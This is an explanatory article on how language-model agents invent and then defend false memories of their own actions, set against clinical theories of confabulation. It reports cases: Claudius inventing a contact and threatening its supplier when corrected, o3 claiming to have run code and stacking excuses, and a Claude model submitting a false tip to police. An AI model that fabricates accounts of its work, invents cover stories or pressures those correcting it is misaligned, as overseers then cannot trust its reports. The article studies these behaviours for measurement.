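# How language model agents defend false memories when corrected

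## What is a false memory in a language model agent?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model agent is such a model placed in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as searching the web or sending an email. Other software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model then proposes the next action. A job can run for hours or days, so the agent needs a record of what it has done, and that record can be wrong.

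A false memory in a language model agent is a record or report of a past event that never happened or happened differently, such as a meeting nobody held or a test the agent never ran. "Memory" here means stored text and output, whether or not the agent experiences remembering.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (LLM stands for large language model), write the loop out in symbols. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, receives an observation oₜ₊₁, and updates its memory:

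mₜ₊₁ = L(mₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The agent uses its updated memory to form a picture of its situation, and it bases its next plan on that picture. In this notation, a false memory is an event in m that matches no action or observation at any earlier step. However, Lin and colleagues count producing text as an action, just like using a tool. When an agent writes that it made a phone call, the writing is a real event even if it never made the call, and an accurate log of the run will contain the sentence.

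### Where an agent's past can live

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in people and machines, divides a model's memory among its parameters, its context window and external storage. Hidden reasoning and the agent's own notes deserve separate treatment, because each can persist or disappear independently.

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. They hold general knowledge, such as what suppliers do and how a progress report usually sounds. Conversations don't normally change them, so an agent that phones a supplier on Monday has no trace of the call in its weights on Tuesday. Some researchers are trying to change this. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes a system called CLAM, in which a second network writes each session into a fixed-size set of numbers in a single pass. A false event stored that way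 would be held at least partly in numbers, so nobody could remove it just by finding and deleting a sentence.

The context window is the text a model can read when it produces its next output. *Context windows*, Anthropic's technical guide for its Claude models, lists standing instructions, every message, tool results, and the model's own output as part of this text. Each reply therefore becomes part of the input for the next turn. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, according to the guide. *AI Meets Brain* reports that models also tend to focus more on the beginning and end of the window than on the middle, so a correction's position in a long conversation may affect how much weight it gets.

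Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and most of it stays hidden from the user. Whether the model can read that reasoning on the next turn depends on the product. Older Claude models lose it between turns, and most recent ones keep it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reread available reasoning from earlier turns by default, which their predecessors did not. Even then, the reasoning does not carry over to a model from another family. Suppose an agent's hidden reasoning on Monday includes "no call yet, will try later", but its visible message says the call took place. If the software drops the reasoning, only the false message remains. An agent asked the next day why it said so may have no record of its reasoning, and any explanation it gives is then a guess. Anthropic saw a milder version of this problem in 2026, when a bug discarded earlier reasoning on every turn. Claude kept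 working with less and less access to its reasons for acting, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

An agent can also write notes to a file, outside its context window, for its own later use. These notes are one kind of memory store, the general term for notes, summaries or extracted facts that software keeps outside the model and puts back into its context later. *RecMem* (2026) describes most such systems as turning conversations into summaries, single facts or linked entries, then fetching the entries that most resemble the current question. Consolidation means rewriting a conversation or run into shorter stored statements. It also happens within a single long job. For example, when a Claude conversation nears the limit of its window, Anthropic's software can replace the earlier turns with a summary.

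*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents will still need a separate memory store even with longer context windows, because a window does not last from one session to the next, cannot pick the relevant item out of months of history, and offers no way to delete a record or control who sees it.

Apart from experiments like CLAM, all of these stores work through text. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* points out that consolidation produces sentences, which the model rereads as context. Retrieved memories, user messages and the model's own earlier remarks all reach the model in the same form, apart from any labels the software attaches. The agent has to rely largely on those labels for source monitoring, which means judging where remembered content came from.

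The software surrounding the model also keeps an event log, which is a record of messages and tool calls. This log can differ from what the model sees. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that the company's servers can trim a conversation before the model sees it, while the customer's own software keeps the full history. Developers can have old tool results trimmed, among other things. The context window may then still contain the agent's sentence about a call but not the tool result that would confirm or refute it.

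### One false sentence, followed through

In an invented example, an agent handles purchasing for a small manufacturer, and a shipment of valves is late. The agent can send email and place calls. On Monday it plans to phone the supplier but never does. On Tuesday the manager asks for an update, and the agent writes, "I spoke to the supplier on Monday. They expect to ship on Friday."

The sentence is now in the context window, and the agent drafts a production schedule around the Friday date. That evening the software consolidates the conversation into a summary that reads "Supplier contacted Monday, shipping Friday." The summary drops the first person, which was the clue that the agent's own message was the only source. A week later, in a new session, the agent retrieves the entry, treats it as fact, and tells the manager that the supplier missed the date it gave by phone.

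A correction could act at several points along the way.

| Stage | What exists at that point | What a correction could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before Tuesday's message goes out | A draft mentioning the call | Software compares the draft with the event log, finds no call and holds the message |
| Later in the same conversation | The sentence, and a schedule built on it | The manager objects; the objection joins the context, where the sentence also remains |
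| Consolidation | A summary in progress | The summary omits the call, or notes that the manager denied it |
| The memory store | A short entry stated as fact | Someone deletes or amends the entry, and any copies |
| The next session | The retrieved entry, without the conversation behind it | The agent checks the entry against the log, or the manager objects again |

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. The agent might concede on Tuesday afternoon, with apparent sincerity, that it never called, while an entry recording the call, which the software extracted that morning, is still in the memory store. The following week, the agent could retrieve that entry and claim again that it called.

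### Four cases that look alike

If the agent had written that the supplier's factory is in Leeds when it is in Leicester, that would be an error about the world. The model may have learned it from bad training data or read it on an out-of-date web page. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) treats a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data as simply misinformed. Checking the claim requires a source outside the agent, such as a map or the supplier's website.

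An agent that says "I spoke to the supplier on Monday" is making a claim about its own history. If a complete event log exists, researchers can use it to check whether the claim is true, which makes false memories easier to study than most false statements.

The same statement could also be a lie. The agent may have had the empty call list in view and reported a call anyway, because training had rewarded reports of finished work. An observer can't distinguish this from an honest mistake by the wording alone, and would need evidence about what information the agent had and the purpose of the statement.

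Next week's session reads "Supplier contacted Monday" in the memory store and repeats it. The report is wrong about what happened on Monday, but it matches the entry. Training the model to be more truthful would therefore do little here, and somebody needs to correct the entry. The session would behave the same way if an outsider had planted it.

The term "agent hallucination", as Lin and colleagues define it, is much broader than any of these. It covers fictitious or mistaken operations in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication, so it includes an impossible plan for tomorrow as well as an invented call last Monday.

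### The first fabrication and its later defence

Fabrication is an agent's first report of an event that did not happen, before anyone has challenged it. A correction is a message or piece of evidence indicating that a reported event did not happen, and it can be true or false. Entrenchment means that a false memory survives true corrections or returns after the agent has accepted one.

Fabrication and entrenchment need separate names because the model is working from different text in each case. When the agent invents the call, its context contains a question about progress and no record of a call, and a call is a likely thing for a progress report to mention. By the time the manager objects, the context also contains the agent's claim, a schedule that relies on it, and the objection. The gap in the record could cause the invention, and something else, perhaps a tendency to agree with earlier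 text, could cause the defence. If so, a remedy for one may not fix the other, so an agent could rarely invent events and still defend the few it does invent.

Between clinging to a false memory and conceding it, an agent can replace it with another false one. Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia*, describes asking the chatbot for literature on a brain region and receiving five references, three of which Emsley could not trace. Told to check an incorrect one, ChatGPT apologised and supplied a "correct" reference, which was also wrong, as was its third attempt. These were errors about the world, made by an early chatbot, but agents can do the same with events. Told that it did not phone the supplier on Monday, the purchasing agent might reply, "You're right, I emailed them." If there was no email either, the agent has given up the phone call but still falsely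 claims that it contacted the supplier on Monday. Anyone measuring entrenchment therefore has to decide first how finely to divide events.

A test of whether agents defend false memories should also measure whether they give up true ones. Suppose an agent did phone a supplier and the log shows a six-minute call, but the manager has forgotten and insists that it never happened. If the agent apologises and deletes the entry, it has given up a true memory in response to a false correction. Now suppose a tester challenges an agent about 100 calls it never made and 100 calls it did make, and the agent withdraws 95 claims from each group. The first group alone would suggest that the agent is open to correction, but its withdrawals carry no information about which calls took place. The important measure is the difference between the two withdrawal rates, which a test that uses only true corrections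 cannot reveal.

### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

The usual word for false output from a language model is "hallucination". An alternative is "confabulation", a psychiatric term for producing false memories without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer it because hallucinations are sensory experiences, which language models don't have. They concede that fewer people know the word. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that "confabulation" is less likely to stigmatise people with mental disorders, but calls both terms anthropomorphising. Emsley prefers "fabrications and falsifications", terms used for research misconduct, but accepts "confabulation" if one assumes there was no malice.

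NIST, the US standards agency, has since adopted the word. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies it to false content that a system presents with confidence, and also to output that contradicts the system's earlier statements in the same context. Read literally, the part about contradiction would also cover an agent's retraction of a false claim.

Researchers define "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines it as a wrong answer that stays wrong however the model is run. No error fits both definitions, so figures for confabulation from the two papers cannot be pooled. Neither definition mentions events or memory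 stores, so the figures also cannot be applied directly to agents.

Other authors object to borrowing psychiatric terms at all. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), "hallucination" suggests a system that was once in touch with reality and no longer is, though a model can produce a false sentence without any such change. Some critics prefer "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports a reply from Gunkel and Coghlan, who consider "bullshit" just as anthropomorphic and the two psychiatric words more apt.

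In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all three. They first object that "confabulation" has many meanings, so it is unclear what chatbot mistakes are being compared to. They accept that limiting the word to false memories of personal events would make the comparison clear, but argue that it would then fail because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. They add that people confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

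The point about a personal past has less force against agents than against the chatbots Pantsar and Fabry had in mind. An agent with tools has a history in a thin sense, because it made some tool calls and not others, and a log can show which. It can therefore be wrong about its own past without having experienced any of it. This doesn't affect their point about purpose, and de Boer and colleagues, who favour the term "confabulation", concede something close to that point. They hold that people and models are alike mainly in observable behaviour, since both fill gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

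## What do agents do when told that an event never happened?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* gives the fullest public account of an agent defending a false memory. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small snack shop from a refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop. Claudius also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window. Its instructions described it as "a digital agent" but also said it owned the business and had a home office.

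### Claudius and "Sarah"

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius became irritated and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". With this threat, Claudius changed the subject from whether Sarah existed to whether Andon Labs was worth keeping as a supplier, without giving any evidence that the conversation had taken place.

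The exchanges continued overnight, and Claudius added that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. This claim was much easier to refute than the first. An agent with a messaging tool could have talked to someone named Sarah, so only a person who knew the staff could dispute that conversation, but anyone could tell that an agent without a body had not visited a house.

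The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. This time the reply was different. Anthropic describes Claudius as alarmed by the confusion over its identity, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. (Its email tool could not send real email.)

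The episode ended on 1 April with another invention. Claudius's notes recorded a meeting at which Anthropic security supposedly told it that it had been modified to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke was real. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled staff, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

Whether the corrections worked depends on the claim. Claudius stopped claiming to be human, but Anthropic doesn't describe it withdrawing its claims about talking with Sarah or signing the contract. The security meeting was a new false memory, saved in its notes, where Claudius could read it again later. A monitor that checked only whether Claudius still claimed to be human would have recorded a success.

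Anthropic does not know what set the episode off or how Claudius recovered. Claudius had been told it was using email when it was really using Slack, which may have given it some reason to be suspicious of its surroundings, but no reason to believe that Sarah existed. Anthropic summarises the night's exchanges and quotes only a few phrases, so readers can't tell how often staff repeated the correction or whether anyone offered Claudius evidence beyond their word.

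Claudius did give in on other matters, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. That correction concerned a policy rather than an event, but it also failed, even though Claudius had agreed with it. If Claudius had conceded at once that Sarah did not exist, the concession alone would therefore have been weak evidence that the matter was settled.

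### The shop's second phase

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*, covers a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It mentions the identity episode only as a past event and reports no repeat. That is mildly encouraging, but the model wasn't the only change. Claudius also got new instructions, a database of customers and orders, a better inventory system, a web browser and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before answering. Any of these might have helped. With a database of orders, for instance, an agent can look up details it would otherwise fill in with a plausible guess.

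Agents in the second phase often backed down when staff corrected them. Seymour Cash, the agent that served as Claudius's chief executive, was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. When a staff member explained that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach". Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour. When told that it had no authority to employ anyone, it withdrew the offer and added that the hire would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway, which made the offer look more provisional than it had been.

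But both corrections were about plans. An agent can drop a plan without contradicting anything it has reported about its past, so these cases are poor evidence of how it would treat a false memory.

A vote on the chief executive's name is more directly about past events. One employee proposed "Big Dawg", and another claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius accepted this without evidence, although the employee had a motive to mislead it. After the name changed again, to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected actual head of the business, and the project's overseers had to step in. In phase one, by contrast, Claudius had rejected a true account of the past from someone in a position to know. An agent this easily persuaded that a vote took place might be persuaded just as easily that a real vote never happened.

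### A prime number that o3 never checked

The other well-known case from spring 2025 leaves less doubt about what happened. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and published the results as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury et al., 2025). This version had no tools, so it could write code but not run it. Every statement that it had run code was therefore false, and nobody needed an event log to establish this.

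The questioners were a mix of people and automated investigators, which are language models set up to test for a particular behaviour in conversation. In 71 of their more than a thousand conversations, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

The dialogue that drew most attention began with a request for a random prime number. It went roughly like this:

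1. o3 supplied a long number and, when the user doubted it, cited overwhelming statistical evidence that the number was prime.
2. Asked for more, it claimed to have tested the number with a Python mathematics library, and displayed what it presented as the program's output, complete with performance figures.
3. The user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3. o3 answered that it had typed the number incorrectly.
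4. It then maintained that it had generated a genuine prime and lost it through a clipboard fault.
5. The genuine prime was no longer available, it added, because it had already closed the program.

Divisibility by 3 is about the easiest property of a large number to check, since a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Any working test for primes would have rejected this number at once.

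The user corrected the number, but o3 was defending its claim that it had run the program. Taken alone, "I typed it incorrectly" is a reasonable explanation, since someone who really had run the program could have miscopied the result. But o3 had no tool for running the program, so the explanation was false. With each later excuse, o3 answered the latest objection and still maintained that the run had happened. The last excuse also ruled out checking the only item that the user could still have asked to see.

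The Andon Labs employee who corrected Claudius, by contrast, denied that the conversation with Sarah had happened, or at least that Sarah existed, and a copying error could not have explained that away. This may be part of why Claudius turned against the supplier while o3 blamed small technical mishaps, but that is only a guess from two cases, with different models in very different settings.

Chowdhury and colleagues also compared o3 with other OpenAI models. The o-series reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than the GPT models did. The researchers warned against treating this as a general comparison of the models' truthfulness. Their caution is justified because the questioners were looking for this kind of claim, and such questioning may be rare in ordinary use. They suggest that the causes of the false claims may include training that rewards correct final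 answers and the loss of hidden reasoning between turns.

### Newer models

Both 2025 cases involve models that their makers have since replaced several times. In the best-publicised recent incident, Claude sent a false tip to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended action, including Claude's submission of sensitive forms on real websites, and says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details of this incident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide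 that had a form for tips, the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

The model's tip also included an invitation for police to get in touch, but no name or contact details, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. Police said in Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) that the tip, dated 18 July, ended up as spam and so never reached investigators. Anthropic notified the authorities in October.

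None of these accounts describes anyone challenging the model about the tip, so nobody knows whether it would have defended the sighting. The incident is evidence only of fabrication, and even that is ambiguous, because the model was told to make up and perform a sample task and may have been filling in the form as a sample witness would.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post from July 2026, describes behaviour closer to a defence. Its author found that if a user sends Claude Opus 5 a message such as "see the below" with nothing below it, the model writes its own text, such as a story or a mathematical proof. When the author asked why it had written this, Claude consistently answered that the text came from the user's prompt, which a user can see is false by scrolling up. But the post is one person's observation, and asking Claude why it wrote the text is a milder challenge than telling it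 that the user never sent it.

Another user report, also from summer 2026, comes from a developer who runs an agent with a permanent memory store. Software surrounding the model wrote a record of a refusal that had never happened. The agent adopted the refusal as its own memory and added details to it, until the developer corrected the record that afternoon. That evening, the same agent told the developer that it had no memory of any previous conversation, even though its context contained a labelled excerpt from one six days earlier. The developer built the system and stores the full text of every call, so the report is easier to check than most, but it is still one person's account of one system.

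Anthropic's cybersecurity tests offer a looser parallel. Anthropic reviewed several incidents in which Claude models had acted on the real internet during tests, and found that the models "tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence" that the internet was real. The mistaken belief came from the models' instructions and concerned their present surroundings, not a past event. But a correction is also a kind of evidence, and these 2026 models discounted evidence against something already in their context. Anthropic had described what it considered milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards, the reports that accompany its model releases.

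Newer models can still invent a personal history, and at least one of them, by one user's account, sticks to a false version of a conversation when asked about it. These cases don't show whether newer models do either less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7 or the pre-release o3. A fair comparison would ask old and new models the same questions with the same tools missing. The shop's second phase changed too much at once to allow that comparison, and the police incident involved no questioning.

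### Why the cases give no rate

People publish conversations that surprise them, and few would publish one in which an agent invents a phone call and apologises when corrected. Agents therefore probably retract false memories in full much more often than the published cases suggest. Many other false memories could have gone unnoticed because the invented event was plausible and nobody had a reason to check.

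The shop's second phase had no episodes like the one with Sarah, but that puts only a loose limit on how often they happen. If they happened at random, on average once every six months of operation, the chance of a six-month run without one would still be e⁻¹, or about 37%. Going from one episode in a month to none in several months is consistent with the problem having been fixed, but it could easily be luck.

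The developer with the permanent memory store reported a search of 88 calls in which the agent had stored memories in view. It found one false denial of having any memory, or 1.1%. If those calls were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 6%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the search looked for particular phrases and could have missed denials worded differently. The figure also covers only denials of memories the agent had, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents defend events that never happened.

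Transluce's 71 conversations do not give a rate for ordinary use either. They make up about 7% of the thousand or so conversations, but that share depends on how the questioners chose their questions. It would rise if they asked only for calculations and fall if they asked only for poems. It would be more useful to measure, among the conversations where o3 claimed to have run code, how often it kept to the claim after a true correction and how many corrections it took before o3 withdrew it.

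### Sorting the replies

Counting of that kind needs categories. The cases suggest six, which are easiest to apply to single claims, because one reply can contain several.

| Response | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Asserts the same event again and adds nothing | The purchasing agent insists: "I did call on Monday" (invented example) |
| Adding detail | Supplies new particulars in support of the event | o3 displays the output of a program it never ran |
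| Blaming the corrector | Puts the fault on the person who objects, or on their organisation | Claudius threatens to replace Andon Labs |
| New cover story | Explains the objection away with another false event | o3's clipboard fault; Claudius's security meeting |
| Partial admission | Gives up part of the claim and keeps the rest | o3 accepts that the number is wrong but not that it ran no code |
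| Full retraction | Withdraws the event and whatever rested on it | The purchasing agent withdraws both the call and the Friday shipping date (invented example) |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Claudius's threat is not quite blame, since there is no record that it called the employee mistaken. Claude Opus 5 attributed its own text to the user, which resembles blame, but it was answering a question and may not have been responding to an accusation. Two raters would probably disagree about cases like these, so a study should report how often its raters agreed.

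"New cover story" includes two situations that a careful study would separate. In the first, the agent keeps its original claim, as when o3 blamed a clipboard fault in a way that still implied the program had run. In the second, the agent drops the claim and explains why it made it, as Claudius did when it used a story about a security meeting to explain why it had said it was a person. The early ChatGPT in Emsley's editorial, which apologised for one wrong reference and supplied another, was closer to Claudius. The person correcting the agent can more easily mistake the second situation for success, because the agent stops repeating the claim it was told was false.

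One way around the problem is to count the false events an agent asserts before and after each correction. In the prime-number dialogue, the count starts at one, for the supposed program run, and reaches at least four by the end, after the agent adds the typing slip, the clipboard fault and the closing of the program. A full retraction brings the count to zero. If an agent drops an invented call but invents an email in the same reply, the count stays the same, so the swap isn't mistaken for a retraction.

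Claudius's record with discounts and the vote suggests that some agents might retract true claims as readily as false ones. The categories therefore also need to be applied to challenges about real events, where the agent should repeat the claim and add accurate detail from the log.

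## Which clinical theories of confabulation fit an agent?

Neurologists have long heard similar replies from patients. HW, a man with widespread frontal lobe damage, correctly told an examiner that he was married with four children. But he said he had been married for four months, when it had been 30 years. When the examiner asked how he had got four children in four months, HW answered, "They are adopted." Bortolotti and Sullivan‐Bissett (2018), in *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, call this secondary confabulation, meaning a further false report that reconciles an earlier one with conflicting facts. o3's claim of a clipboard fault served the same purpose.

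Clinicians have argued for more than a century about why patients confabulate, and good experiments support some of their theories. These theories may not fit agents, because similar replies from patients and agents can have different causes. A theory might also fit only in part, for example by explaining why an agent invents an event but not why it defends one.

### What confabulating patients do

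Clinicians commonly distinguish four forms of confabulation. The simplest is an intrusion, an invented item in a memory test. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017), patients copied an abstract figure and then drew it again from memory. Eleven of the 15 patients added things that were not there, such as houses or rockets, when drawing from memory, but none did so while copying.

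Momentary confabulations are false statements in conversation, often in answer to a question. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who needed to be admitted. The friend's neurologist, he said, had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

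Fantastic confabulations are implausible. Some of Triviño and colleagues' patients took the hospital for an art exhibition or recalled incredible journeys. Patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation act on their false ideas, are disoriented and have severe memory loss. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after a brain aneurysm burst. She was convinced that she worked at the clinic, and she repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions to see her patients.

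Claudius's conversation with Sarah resembles a momentary confabulation, and its visit to the Simpsons' house resembles a fantastic one. The behaviourally spontaneous form, in which patients act on their false memories, is harder to apply to agents. The psychiatrist could have talked about her patients without leaving her chair, so her doctors learned more from the fact that she left. An agent speaks and acts through the same text output, and whether it acts on a false memory depends largely on its tools and its next task. The purchasing agent built a schedule around an invented shipping date because its job required a schedule.

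Resistance to correction takes several forms in patients. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes A.R., a 77-year-old woman who recounted journeys she had never made, especially after seeing pictures of foreign cities. When doctors pointed out discrepancies, she gave plausible explanations for them and for why she had no photographs. o3's claim that it had closed the program containing the real prime number is similar. Schnider's patient, a psychiatrist, kept looking for the patients she expected even after failing to find them.

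Another of Belli and colleagues' patients, A.G., knew very well that his memory was failing but was still certain, wrongly, that his sister was stealing from his house. His doctors had some difficulty deciding whether this was a confabulation or a delusion. An agent that routinely warns users that its memory may contain errors could likewise keep asserting a particular false claim.

### Filling gaps

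The oldest theory is that patients invent events to fill gaps in their memory and avoid the embarrassment of having no answer. If so, they should invent an answer wherever there is a gap. Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery, a structured interview, tests this with questions that almost nobody could answer, such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, patients do not fill every gap, and the results on these questions count against the theory. One patient, A.R., confabulated on five of the battery's 165 questions but correctly answered "I don't know" to all 30 that called for it. Schnider also rejects gap filling as an explanation for patients who act on their confabulations, though he accepts that it explains some momentary confabulations.

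A comparable test for an agent would ask what a supplier said in their third phone call when the log contains only two. An agent that fills every gap would invent a third call, while one that behaves like A.R. would answer that it has no record of one.

Gap filling is a reasonable account of fabrication in agents if we drop the idea that embarrassment drives it. If training rewards an attempted answer more than an admission of ignorance, a model will tend to attempt one, whether or not it minds looking ignorant. The theory explains entrenchment much less well. Once the manager has said that nobody phoned the supplier on Monday, the agent knows what happened and has no gap to fill. It may have a new gap, though, because it now has to explain why it reported the call. Claudius's invented meeting with security filled a gap of that kind.

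### Poor planning and control

Another theory attributes confabulation to memory loss combined with damage to executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and control their own thinking. The best evidence for it is that some patients' executive functions recover at about the time they stop confabulating. But Schnider's group compared patients who acted on their confabulations with other patients whose memory loss was just as severe, and found no difference in executive functions. A.R.'s scores on tests of executive function were largely normal, and Triviño and colleagues' patients stopped most of their confabulating without improving significantly on any executive test.

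If this theory applied to agents, better planners and reasoners should confabulate less. The cases so far offer little evidence on this, but in Transluce's tests OpenAI's reasoning models confabulated more than its GPT models. Those models differed in many ways besides reasoning ability, so the result is not strong evidence against the theory, but there is no positive reason to apply it to agents either.

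### A filter for what belongs to the present

Schnider instead asked why some patients confuse reality, and he took their false stories to be one result of that confusion. In his account, the brain checks each memory as it comes to mind and signals if it does not relate to the present. The signal comes from the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. It arrives 200 to 300 milliseconds after the memory is activated, before the person consciously recognises its content. Without the signal, a retired psychiatrist's memory of having patients to see feels like a current duty.

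Schnider's group tests this filter with a picture task:

1. The participant sees a long series of pictures. Some appear more than once, and for each picture the participant says whether it has already appeared.
2. In this first run, a picture that looks familiar must be a repeat, so a sense of familiarity is enough to answer correctly.
3. After a break, the participant sees the same pictures in a different order. The instruction is to answer "yes" only if a picture has already appeared in the current run.
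4. Every picture now looks familiar. When one makes its first appearance in the second run, the correct answer is "no", and familiarity pushes the participant towards "yes".
5. The researchers count how many of these first appearances the participant wrongly calls repeats.

Healthy people find this easy. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016), 19 healthy adults did a version of this task and were right about more than 96% of first appearances in the second run. Patients with severe memory loss who do not confabulate make about as many errors in the second run as in the first. Patients who confuse reality give far more wrong "yes" answers in the second run, and the more disoriented they are, the larger this increase. Schnider's group found that when a patient's performance returned to normal, the confabulations stopped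 too.

Extinction, which is learning that a cue no longer leads to the outcome it used to, is the part of the theory most relevant to correction. Schnider proposes that the filter uses the same brain signal as extinction. In one experiment, patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as other patients with memory loss did, but had more trouble switching faces when the target stopped appearing on the first one. The psychiatrist had a similar problem on a larger scale, because she kept believing she had patients even though none appeared.

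Dalla Barba and La Corte object that 200 to 300 milliseconds is too short to verify a memory such as dinner at a restaurant last night. This seems to miss the point slightly, because Schnider's filter detects only whether a memory belongs to the present, which is narrower than checking that it is true. It is harder to answer their other objection, that the task covers about half an hour at most, while patients confabulate about events from years ago. Schnider limits the theory to patients who confuse reality, and he accepts that the task may predict little in groups of patients selected for a single disease without regard to how severe their impairments are.

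He also describes a patient who was so wary of the second run that he denied that any picture was a repeat, which avoided every false "yes". The usual pattern of errors appeared only after the testers told him that they would also count the repeats he recognised. An agent that withdraws every claim as soon as someone objects would need the same kind of check.

Agents have the problem that the filter solves, since an entry from March may differ from a message sent this morning by little more than a timestamp or a session label. But the picture task would need changes before it could test a model. With both runs in its context window, the model could look back through the text, so the task would test reading rather than filtering. If consolidation had merged the two runs into one summary, the model could not answer correctly. A useful version would keep both runs and vary how clearly the software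 labels them.

### Do the stories flatter?

Some researchers, notably Aikaterini Fotopoulou, argue that patients' wishes shape what they confabulate. One of her patients, RM, had once been named player of the year at his school's football club, but often said he had won the award four or five years in a row. Bortolotti and Sullivan‐Bissett, who retell the case, suggest that such distortions can help people with severe memory loss keep up their confidence.

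But patients also confabulate about unpleasant events, as Dalla Barba and La Corte point out, and the patients Schnider studied mostly invented meetings and family obligations. Liverani and colleagues, including Schnider, tested whether pleasant material gets past the filter more easily by using his picture task with half pleasant and half neutral pictures. Participants were slightly less accurate with the pleasant ones, but the brain signal associated with filtering was just as strong for both. This is evidence that pleasantness doesn't affect the filter in healthy people. Wishes could still shape the story once the filter has failed, a possibility Schnider accepts.

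There is no reason to assume that agents need self-esteem, but training could produce a similar slant by rewarding reports of finished work. The invented call and o3's invented program run both made the work look more thorough than it was. Claudius's invented conversation with Sarah did not obviously do so. Testing for a slant would require counting how many of an agent's false memories make its work look better and how many make it look worse. Even a clear slant would not show whether the agent was confabulating or lying, because a liar would also choose the flattering version.

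### Routine events remembered as particular ones

Dalla Barba's theory starts from the observation that most confabulations are ordinary. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital will often say that yesterday he went to work, or had dinner at home as usual. He did those things many times before, but not yesterday. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that patients like this mistake a repeated event for a unique one. Memory traces of a particular day are weak, and when brain damage destroys them or makes them inaccessible, the much stronger traces of a routine take their place.

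The theory distinguishes temporal consciousness, a person's awareness of their own past, present and future, from knowing consciousness, which covers impersonal facts such as who is president. In confabulation, temporal consciousness still works but gets the wrong material. Dalla Barba and La Corte locate temporal consciousness in the hippocampus and report that patients whose hippocampus is completely destroyed on both sides lose their personal memories but do not confabulate.

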